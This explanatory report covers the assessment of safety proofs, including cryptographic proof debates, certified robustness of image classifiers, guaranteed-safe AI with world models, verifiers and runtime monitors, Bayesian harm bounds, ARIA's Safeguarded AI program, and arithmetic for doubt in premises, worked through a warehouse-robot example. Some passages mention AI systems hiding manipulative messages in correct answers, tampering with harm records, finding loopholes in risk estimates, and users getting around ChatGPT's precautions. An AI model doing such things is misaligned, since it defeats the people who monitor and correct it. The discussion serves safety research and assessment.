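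Many proofs replace a hash function with a "random oracle", an imaginary function whose answers are completely random. Goldreich, the defender of rigor, is stricter about this than the critics, Koblitz and Menezes. They consider it less risky than some other idealizations, such as the one in the Bluetooth proof. He thinks it is a good sanity check that people have mistaken for evidence of real security, and would prefer to abolish it. He also concedes that theorists often neglect how much security a reduction loses, which is one of Koblitz and Menezes's main complaints.

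Other cryptographers have taken positions in between. Damgård, in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*, argues that both theorists and practitioners overlook or misunderstand what proofs mean for real systems. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), a theorist grants that Koblitz has made serious points. He also recalls telling an operating system's designer that the formula meant to show the system had no leaks was true of every function. The designer calmly replied that they would have to find another formula to prove.

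Goldreich has the better explanation of the TLS, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi failures, which came from what the researchers had modeled. His explanation doesn't cover the faulty proofs that Koblitz and Menezes list for 35 kinds of scheme, though formal proofs can catch that sort of mistake. Learning that only the definition was wrong should not reassure an assessor much, because the definition and the proof come from the same prover. The assessor can ask the prover to meet both Goldreich's demand for clear definitions and Koblitz and Menezes's demand for modest claims.

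### Certified robustness of neural networks

A neural network that recognizes objects in images can mislabel an image that somebody has changed too slightly for a person to notice. A robustness certificate is a proof that the network gives the same label to a particular image and every image within distance r of it. The threat model is the choice of r and the distance measure. A common measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values.

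Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get such certificates by adding random noise to many copies of an image, labeling each copy, and returning the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. If p is above ½, no image within distance

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

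can have a different most common label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This is because moving the image by a distance d can lower p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) at worst, which stays above ½ as long as d is less than r. In practice, p has to be estimated from a sample, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

Suppose the robot company uses this method on its camera images, with color values between 0 and 1. If σ is 0.5 and 99% of the noisy copies of an image get the label "person", then Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and r ≈ 1.16. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 color values, so if an attacker changes them all equally, the certificate covers a change of only about 0.003 to each, less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of √3 ≈ 1.73, which is outside the certificate. A piece of tape that changed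 every value in a 50 by 50 pixel patch by 0.5 would be a change of about 43.

Within the certified distance, the guarantee is still stronger than a test because it covers every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. Researchers have often broken defenses that their designers had tested only against known attacks. But a certificate guarantees only that the label won't change within that distance, even if the label is wrong, as when the network mistakes a person for a shelf.

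For this reason, researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and with a large enough certified distance. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues achieved 49% at a distance of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71% by using a second network to remove the noise before labeling the image. If the prover picks a smaller distance, the percentage can rise but never fall, so it means little without the distance. The assessor should start from the changes that could happen in the warehouse, such as tape, glare or a dirty lens, and ask how far each changed image is from the original.

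## Testing the world model in guaranteed-safe AI

A robustness certificate covers the label a network gives to a slightly altered image. The consequences in the warehouse also depend on floors, brakes and people, so a proof about them needs a world model. Guaranteed-safe AI is a proposal to require such proofs for powerful AI systems.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that testing alone can't give enough confidence in AI systems. People evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues took engineering as their model for doing better. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures has since helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

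### The parts of a guarantee

The proposal has three components: a specification, a world model and a verifier. The verifier checks that the AI system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The AI system proposes actions, which take effect only if the verifier approves them.

By the paper's main definition, a guaranteed-safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that meets three criteria:

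- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier guarantees that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or something comparable.
- The world model covers every future effect of the system and its surroundings that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it errs toward allowing too much.

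An appendix defines the world model mathematically as a function that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The model can therefore include both probabilities, such as "the brakes fail once in a million stops", and ranges of possibilities, such as "a person approaches at some speed between 0 and 2.2 m/s", without specifying how likely each speed is. The specification ψ assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each combination of a policy π, the rule by which the AI system picks actions, and a world model m. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system passes if the result is in a permitted range.

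Dalrymple and colleagues also grade the possible versions of each component:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
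| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The levels rank approaches by how much safety they would provide if they succeeded, so a high level isn't evidence of success. The robot company wrote its world model by hand, as engineers do for aircraft controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-written models to reach level 4 or 5. The company's proof is also short enough to put its verifier at level 10, but the assumed walking speed is still wrong.

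### From the model to the warehouse

Let R be the set of everything the real robot and its surroundings can do, M the set of everything the world model allows, and Φ the set of all behaviors that satisfy the specification φ. The guarantee carries over from the model to the real warehouse in one step:

if R ⊆ M and M ⊆ Φ, then R ⊆ Φ.

If every real behavior is among the model's behaviors (R ⊆ M), and every model behavior satisfies φ (M ⊆ Φ), then the real system satisfies φ. The verifier proves that M ⊆ Φ, but it can't prove that R ⊆ M, because people find out what a real warehouse can do only by observing it. In the company's original proof, M includes approaches only up to 0.5 m/s, but R includes people walking at 1.5 m/s, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the real system satisfies φ.

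The most ambitious kind of world model in the 2024 paper would come with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics. That proof would relate two mathematical models, and somebody would still need to know the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even with a perfect knowledge of physics, nobody could determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

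A model is a sound over-approximation if R ⊆ M, meaning that it leaves out nothing that can really happen. Such a model can be accurate without being exact. If it covers every speed up to 2.2 m/s at which a person might approach the robot, it is right about someone walking at 1.1 m/s, although it doesn't predict their speed. It also needs no information about where they are going or whether they are looking at a packing list.

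The cost is that the robot has to be safe around people who may never turn up. If the robot travels at v meters per second and people approach at up to w, the proof from the beginning of this report works whenever

2 − 0.2v − v²/4 − w(0.2 + v/2) ≥ 0.

The terms after the 2 are the distances that the robot covers while reacting, that it covers while braking, and that the person covers in the meantime. Solving for v gives the fastest robot the company could prove safe:

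| Fastest approach the model allows | Fastest robot with a proof | Time to cross a 30 m aisle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 15 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.3 m/s | 23 s |
| 2.2 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 30 s |
| 5 m/s | 0.35 m/s | 86 s |
| 8 m/s | 0.09 m/s | more than 5 minutes |

At 10 m/s, a person would cover the whole 2 m before the robot reacted, so the company could only prove the safety of a robot that never moves. In general, a larger M makes R ⊆ M easier to believe and M ⊆ Φ harder to prove. If the proof fails, the real robot may still be safe, because the behavior that broke the proof may never happen.

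### The objections

Nora Ammann, who helped coordinate the 2024 paper, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considered the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantive.

Dickson's main objection is that R ⊆ M will fail for anything complicated. He expects guarantees to apply at best to simplified and uncertain representations of the world, and only for short periods. A model also needs detailed data about the starting conditions, which people often can't collect. He points out that engineers verified the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but nobody proved that the lander would land. A customer would also need some way to know that the machine in front of them is the machine in the proof.

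Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing tool, and is not against formal verification. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that the guaranteed-safe AI proposal hasn't solved the safety problem but "moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather people spent that time directly on threat modeling, asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

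In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds adds that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they discuss whether guarantees are feasible, and about powerful general AI when they discuss why guarantees matter. If the same person did both, this would be close to what Pfleiderer calls a chameleon, but Hatfield-Dodds grants that different people often make the two arguments.

Ammann thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, and that it works less well for problems that depend on what individual people do. She argues that it matters because many narrow applications could together protect infrastructure that a dangerous AI system might attack. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also means that a proof about a power grid gives no assurance about the general-purpose AI system that helped design it.

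Dalrymple and colleagues have a more ambitious reply to the worry that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most alarming AI systems are ones that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such reliability is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. The argument has some merit, but to cause harm, an AI system needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might propose. The system's own predictions might also take a form that no human could audit.

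### Generous where it costs nothing

Ammann's first reply to Dickson is that a guarantee needs a model that is accurate but not necessarily exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature or including every starting condition.

This is a good reply, and it also helps the assessor. Every exact model of a warehouse is wrong in some detail, so finding an error in one proves little. A bound is a much clearer claim, and one person walking at 0.6 m/s is enough to refute the company's bound.

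But an interested prover can make a model very generous in ways that don't threaten the proof. The robot company could allow a thousand people in the aisle, approaching from every direction in front of the robot and stopping and starting as they please, and call its model a conservative over-approximation while keeping the 0.5 m/s limit. The proof would still hold, because only the speed and distance of the nearest person matter. An assessor should therefore look for the assumptions that can be loosened least without breaking the proof, and try to find real cases that violate them.

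Ammann's most detailed example is about viruses. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann answers that one could guarantee that a virus can't infect people by checking that no pairing of its proteins with those on the surface of human cells lets it in. This would reject some helpful gene therapies, which also need to enter cells, but over-approximation usually rules out some acceptable cases.

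The check is far easier than simulating a body, but it is an over-approximation only if viruses always enter cells through a pair of proteins. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell surface, so a model that left out sugars would miss this attachment. A company that sells DNA synthesis machines would have little reason to look for such omissions. Steve Omohundro, another of the 2024 paper's authors, prefers a simpler scheme in which a biosafety board lists the permitted DNA sequences and the machine provably makes nothing else. Such a proof needs no model of the human body, though the board still has to judge which sequences are safe.

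Human psychology is even harder to model. An AI system might hide a manipulative message in an otherwise correct answer. Ammann suggests demanding a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give the answer or decline, and that choice conveys at most one bit of information. When a reader asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology, another suggested assuming that messages shorter than some number of bits can't harm a person. The second reader admitted that nobody knows a good value for the number, and that the time the AI takes to answer could carry extra information. The number plays the same role as the 0.5 m/s, but we have no instrument to measure it.

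Hatfield-Dodds calls the idea that useful sound over-approximations are feasible "risible". The robot table shows that this is too sweeping, since a robot that travels at 1 m/s is useful and the model behind its safety proof allows for brisk walkers. But that model leaves out shelves. If it let a person appear at any distance from the robot, no moving robot could be proved safe, so the company would need to fence off the gaps between shelves or give the robot a way to see around them.

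### Watching for a false model

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If observations conflict with the world model, a trustworthy fallback takes over. Switching the system off isn't always safe, as with a self-driving car on a highway, so the fallback has to be able to bring the system to a safe state.

The usual design, called the Simplex architecture, combines a capable but unverified controller, a simpler verified controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the architecture's purpose as letting the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety hold.

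Suppose the robot company adds a monitor that measures how fast people approach and brakes the robot if anyone exceeds 0.5 m/s. The monitor would correctly detect that the world model was wrong, but it wouldn't prevent a collision with someone walking at 1.5 m/s. The robot already brakes whenever a person comes into view, and at that walking speed this is too late.

Monitoring works much better for the brakes. The robot can measure how quickly it slows each time it stops. If a dusty floor cuts the braking rate from 2 to 1 m/s², the robot can limit its speed to 1.3 m/s, and the proof for people approaching at 0.5 m/s holds again. But the robot has to detect the weaker braking before it meets somebody, perhaps by testing its brakes in an empty aisle.

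*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what a safety case must show for a design with a main controller, a monitor and a fallback. The monitor must detect hazards early enough, and the fallback must be able to keep the system safe. The analysis must also cover anything the main controller and the fallback share, such as sensors, power and processors. For example, a strip of tape on a robot's only camera would blind both the main controller and the monitor.

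An interested prover can exploit the monitor's settings too. False alarms cost the company money, which gives it a reason to set the alarm threshold high. If the monitor then never raises an alarm, the assessor can't tell whether the model is always right or the threshold is too high. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) notes that the main controller's freedom depends on how much of the fallback's safe region is certified. Its method enlarges that freedom by computing the region for current conditions as the robot moves. A company could get the same freedom by overstating what its fallback can do. The assessor can test for both problems by walking quickly toward the robot behind a dummy and checking whether the monitor raises an alarm in time.

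Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but that it would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee" but not of the design, because the theorem is conditional and the monitor checks part of the condition.

### Shorter promises

Dickson expects guarantees to last only for short periods, and Ammann answers that short ones may be enough. In one version of Simplex, the verifier only checks whether the fallback could still rescue the system about two steps ahead. If it couldn't, the fallback takes over immediately, so the verifier never has to show that the main controller is safe in the long run.

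This removes the most obvious way to abuse a short horizon. Without it, the company could prove that the robot will hit nobody in the next half second, even when a collision a moment later is already unavoidable. But the verifier still relies on the world model to determine which states the fallback can rescue. With the 0.5 m/s premise, it would let the robot drive at 2 m/s because the model would wrongly predict that braking could always prevent a collision.

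Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of time. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof for n steps will satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.001, that is 99% for 10 steps and 37% for 1,000. Verifying the robot for ten steps at a time doesn't help by itself, because the figure still falls to 37% after a hundred renewals. Renewal helps if new observations lower ε by making the model more reliable, or if the verifier catches an error and stops the robot. The assessor should ask for the probability of failure over a year's work and for the evidence behind ε, because a company that chooses ε freely can get any figure it likes from the formula.

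### Assumptions in the open

Ammann's broadest reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and this one makes them explicit. Someone who relies on a test assumes that later conditions will resemble those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that completes a million miles without trouble. Its record might stop being a good guide if human drivers learned to drive more aggressively around such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that regulators and the public will be able to challenge the assumptions behind a guarantee, as in other safety-critical industries.

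This reply is the strongest, and it also answers Hatfield-Dodds. Moving a problem can make it easier, as when the robot proof turned a vague question about safety into one about walking speed. But the benefit depends on the kind of world model the prover supplies. A neural network that simulates the warehouse is explicit in that every number in it is in a file, but nobody could find the assumed walking speed by reading that file. Even a readable model doesn't list what it omits. The threat modeling that Hatfield-Dodds prefers is a good way to look for those omissions, so an assessor has reason to want it as well as a world model.

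The reply also doesn't settle whether the proof is about the right machine. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each proof to a specific system, along with hardware that reveals tampering. This would stop a company from proving one version of its software safe and installing another, but it wouldn't show that the brakes perform as modeled.

### Bounding harm over many models

A prover can consider many world models and act on the most worrying of those that remain plausible, instead of defending one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee whose members each have a theory of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee always acts on the highest risk that any member predicts, it will never underestimate the true risk.

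Some theories are much less plausible than others, so the method weighs them. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes's rule updates it as data come in. The theories then go in order from most to least probable. A theory makes the shortlist if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (the prior probability of the true theory),

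then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk that any theory on the shortlist predicts. They have a related result for data that consist of independent draws from one fixed source. There, a suitably cautious theory gives a correct bound once there are enough data, but the theorem doesn't say how many are enough.

The method is much harder to abuse than a single model, but the prover can still choose the prior. Suppose the robot company considers only two theories. According to theory A, nobody approaches the robot fast enough to get hit. According to theory B, one person in a hundred does. The company has watched 100 people and seen no fast walkers. This was certain to happen under A and had a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, under B. With α at 0.001, the result depends on how plausible the company found B beforehand:

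| Prior probability of B | Probability of B after the data | Is B on the shortlist? | Bound on the risk per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.37% | Yes | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.037% | No | 0 |

If B is true, the theorem covers the first row with a δ just over 0.1, so the bound had an almost 90% chance of holding. For the second row, δ would have to be more than 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Checking the mathematics can't expose the company, because the condition depends on the prior of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory is true.

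More data would help. If B is true, the chance of watching 500 people without seeing a fast walker is under 1%, and a single fast walker rules out A. A skewed prior therefore matters most when data are scarce, as they are for rare accidents. Data can't raise the probability of a theory with a prior of zero, or of one that nobody listed, such as a theory that includes forklifts. Watching another 400 people in the packing area wouldn't help either.

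Some theories can also never be told apart using ordinary data. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about when harm occurs with one about when somebody records it. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so the data don't change their relative probability from the prior. The shortlist helps because it keeps both theories when α is small enough. An AI system could then avoid tampering with the records if tampering is harmful under the theory about actual harm.

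Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a payout was too high. The 1,024 possible theories about the payouts all had the same prior. A bound that holds with 95% probability would require α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging the risk over all the theories.

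The team lists this overcaution as an open problem, along with the difficulty of calculating the probabilities for realistic theories. They also ask how to ensure that an AI system proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. An assessor can at least rerun the calculation with other priors, which is easier than building a new world model. If the bound drops from 1% to 0 when the prior drops from 1% to 0.1%, the company's data aren't enough to establish how large the risk is.

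### ARIA changes course

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it in early 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November 28, Dalrymple explained why the program was changing direction. The program had planned to fund a team to develop specialized AI for writing models and proofs. But general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought they could soon do most of this work. ARIA moved the £18 million for that team into tools for modeling and verification. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to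 protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

ARIA says it moved from physical systems to software because the need is urgent and software gives quicker feedback. Critics could see the move as a concession, because R ⊆ M is easiest to establish for software. The move also has a precedent in an earlier American program, in which software that included the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. But proofs about software still depend on models of hardware and attackers, as seL4's own list of assumptions shows.

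Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the program's new thesis, comes close to Hatfield-Dodds's point that the problem moves into the world model. As AI makes proofs easy to produce, she writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then need to audit carefully. The program is funding tools to help them, for instance by pointing out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She treats monitoring as an additional layer of defense.

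Ammann also writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. One open challenge she lists, which was also one of Dickson's objections, is how someone who didn't produce a proof can know that it is about the system in question. Hatfield-Dodds had called guaranteed-safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. In May 2026 ARIA was still building and testing its tools, but its call for cybersecurity projects included a separate track for teams that would attack the verified systems, which is a good way to find assumptions that the builders missed.

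### World models that machines learn

Nobody can write a model of every warehouse by hand, so researchers want AI systems to learn world models that a verifier can analyze. Delgrange (2026) sets out a research agenda for this in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, using a warehouse robot as the example. The robot trains mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it.

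Delgrange proposes that the robot keep estimating how far its model differs from reality in each place, and that the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data. Existing methods can't yet do this. Some need an accurate model of the dangers in advance, some need complete knowledge of how the environment behaves, and others don't scale to large problems. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) similarly reports that the futures generated by learned models are still hard to verify at scale.

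The shortcut also shows why a model that is usually right can be unsafe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner tends to favor actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If the model overlooks a danger on one route in a hundred, a robot that picks routes at random will take such a route 1% of the time. A robot that picks the fastest route predicted to be safe may take one far more often, because leaving traffic out of the model can make a route look fast. Searching for a good plan then has the same effect as an interested prover's search for a convenient premise, even though nobody intends to mislead.

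A learned model's average accuracy is therefore of little use to an assessor. It is more useful to measure the model's accuracy on the plans the robot actually chooses, with data that the company didn't use for training. In Delgrange's warehouse, someone would have to count the forklifts at the shortcut to get that data.

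## Turning doubt about premises into doubt about safety

Even after timing walkers and counting forklifts, an assessor will usually have a credence in a premise rather than certainty. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, such as 95% that the brakes are as good as the company assumed. Because the proof is valid, the assessor can use these credences to work out how sure to be that the robot is safe.

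### Adding up the doubts

Define the doubt in a statement as one minus its credence, so that someone who is 95% sure of a premise has a doubt of 5%. The conclusion of a valid proof can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So, for premises γ₁ to γₙ,

doubt in φ ≤ doubt in γ₁ + … + doubt in γₙ.

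According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes first proved this in 1966, and Ernest Adams later made it the basis of a logic for uncertain premises.

If the assessor is 99% sure of each of ten premises, they can be at least 90% sure of the conclusion. If they are 95% sure of each, the minimum drops to 50%. Both minimums hold however the premises are related. If the ten premises at 95% are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they are either all true or all false, perhaps because they all come from the same survey, the chance is 95%.

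The worst case can occur. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, you can be 99.9% sure of each ticket that it will lose. Together, these premises imply that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. Only one premise can be false at a time, so the doubts add up without overlap, to exactly 1. As Adams and Levine point out, such a result takes many premises. A conclusion that follows from a few nearly certain premises is itself nearly certain.

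The bound is too pessimistic when the premises include a backup. Suppose a robot has two brakes, and the assessor's doubts are 1% for the camera and 2% for each brake. The doubts add up to 5%. Because either brake can stop the robot, a refined version of the theorem halves the doubt about each one, which lowers the bound to 3%. If the brakes fail independently of each other, the doubt is only about 1.04%. The refined version also ignores any premise that the proof doesn't need.

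Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this arithmetic on part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. The claim was that an AI developer could detect a new kind of AI-assisted cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. Seven separate judgments supported the claim. To be 95% sure of it, an assessor would have to be about 99.3% sure of each judgment, whether they added the doubts or multiplied the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult to achieve, and the full safety case is much larger. (They describe the sum as assuming independence, but it doesn't need to.)

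They also noticed that a more thorough safety case tends to get a lower score, because each added claim adds some doubt. An assessor who relied on the scores alone would penalize the seL4 team for its frank list of assumptions and reward a company that put everything into one vague premise. But the doubt exists whether or not anyone lists it, so the assessor should split up broad premises before putting numbers on them, and include some doubt for premises that nobody has thought of.

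A formal proof removes one large source of doubt, the steps themselves. *AI for software engineering* (2025) cites a warning by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that if a program has 5,000 modules, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole program has less than a 1% chance of being correct. A long informal argument has the same problem. With a good proof checker, even a proof of 17 million lines adds very little doubt, and the assessor can concentrate on the premises.

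### When a premise is false

So far, the calculation has assumed the worst about what happens if a premise fails. But an unsound proof can still have a true conclusion, for instance if the robot really brakes at 3 m/s² and not at the assumed 2 m/s². Probability theory accounts for this by splitting the possibilities in two:

P(φ) = P(φ | Γ) P(Γ) + P(φ | not Γ) P(not Γ).

Here P(φ | Γ) is the probability that φ is true given that all the premises are. For a valid proof this is 1, so harm can come only from the other branch:

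P(not φ) = P(not φ | not Γ) × P(not Γ).

If there is a 5% chance that a premise is false, and a 10% chance that the robot hits somebody if so, the risk is 0.5%.

Some proofs conclude that harm is very unlikely instead of impossible. Suppose a proof puts the risk of a fatal accident at one in a billion. The assessor thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a premise is false, and a 1 in 100 risk of an accident if it is. The total risk is

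(999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/100) ≈ 1/100,000.

This total is ten thousand times the figure in the proof, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that a premise is false. Lowering the proven risk to one in a trillion would hardly change the total, while halving the doubt about the premises would halve it.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied this formula to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. They argue that an expert who reports a risk of one in a billion has estimated the risk given that the expert's argument is sound, and that arguments are flawed far more often than one time in a billion. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many other flawed papers are never retracted.

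Their main example is about particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time. Any dangerous strangelets would have ended up inside stars and destroyed them, so the rate at which astronomers see stars explode limits how often such collisions can produce dangerous strangelets. Dar and colleagues calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year.

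Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The case for the collider's safety did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the machine had been running for five years. The physicists had counted the Earth's survival so far as evidence that such collisions are harmless. But even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, anyone able to ask the question would be living on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and got a risk below one in a trillion, so the conclusion held up even though the original argument was unsound.

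The best remedy is another argument with different premises. When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva might create a black hole, Giddings and Mangano answered in three layers:

- According to several physical theories, such a black hole would evaporate immediately.
- If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made black holes that got stuck in the Earth long ago, and we would have noticed.
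- If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, any black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure because a disaster would require all three layers to fail. An assessor can ask the robot company to add a layer, such as a pressure-sensitive bumper with its own proof that it stops the robot before it can injure anyone. If each proof has a 1% chance of resting on a false premise, and those chances are independent, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both do, but the chances aren't independent if both proofs assume that people walk at 0.5 m/s.

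Some probabilities are too small for even three layers to justify. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable, so the chance that the physicists were wrong about something matters far more than the 10⁻⁴⁰.

This reasoning doesn't forbid every action, because the assessor needs some reason to think that harm would follow if a premise failed. For the robot, that reason is obvious. Nobody has a perfect argument that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster.

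### Doubt that doesn't grow with use

Doubt about a premise has one great advantage over an ordinary failure rate. Compare two machines:

- Machine A has no proof and a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each time someone uses it.
- Machine B has a proof that it never fails. The premises are 99% likely to be true, and if they are false, it fails once in 1,000 uses.

Machines A and B each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on the first use. Over 100,000 uses, however, A has only a 37% chance of never failing, while B has a 99% chance, because B can run forever without failing if the premises of its safety proof are true.

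*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses this idea to explain how regulators can reasonably certify aircraft software. An airliner model may make more than 60 million flights, but its makers might manage only about a thousand test flights before certification. Testing alone can't support a claim about so many flights. Inspecting the software can support one, if it gives the regulator enough confidence that there are no serious faults. In case there are some, the regulator can use the test flights as evidence about the first six months of service, when the fleet is small, and then use those six months as evidence about the next period, when the fleet is larger.

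This advantage applies only if the truth of the premises doesn't change over time, as with the premise that the brake controller has no bugs. Whether the floor is dusty can change every day, so doubt about it does accumulate, as it did for the world model that could go wrong at each step.

### Finding the premises that matter

An assessor with limited time can decide which premises to check first by computing each quantity's break-even value, the value at which the safety property no longer follows from the premises. The break-even value for the speed at which people approach the original robot is 0.5 m/s.

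For the braking rate b, start with the easiest case, a person standing still. The robot covers 0.4 m while reacting and 2²/2b = 2/b meters while braking, and it has 2 m in which to stop. So the proof needs

0.4 + 2/b ≤ 2,

which means that b must be at least 1.25 m/s². Below that, the robot hits people who aren't even moving.

A break-even value depends on the other assumptions. If people approach at 0.5 m/s instead of standing still, the break-even values for braking rate, camera range and reaction time are exactly the 2 m/s², 2 m and 0.2 s that the company assumed. The company picked the highest walking speed for which the proof worked, which left no margin in any of these assumptions.

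The repaired robot, which travels at 1 m/s, does better. If someone approaches at 1.5 m/s, it stops with 0.5 m to spare. Changing one quantity at a time gives these break-even values:

| Quantity | Assumed | Break-even | What the assessor already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach speed | 1.5 m/s | 2.2 m/s | Normal walking is about 1.5 m/s |
| Braking rate | 2 m/s² | 1.33 m/s² | It can be 1 m/s² on a dusty floor |
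| Distance at which the camera sees a person | 2 m | 1.5 m | A shelf can hide someone until they are 1 m away |
| Reaction time | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | The company can measure it directly |

The floor and shelves are both known to cross their break-even values in this warehouse, so the proof doesn't yet apply there. The assessor should now spend the morning examining them rather than timing more walkers.

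Changing one quantity at a time can miss unsafe combinations, though. Suppose the robot brakes at 1.6 m/s², sees 1.8 m ahead and reacts in 0.25 s. Each figure is on the safe side of its break-even value, but together they leave the robot 7.5 cm short.

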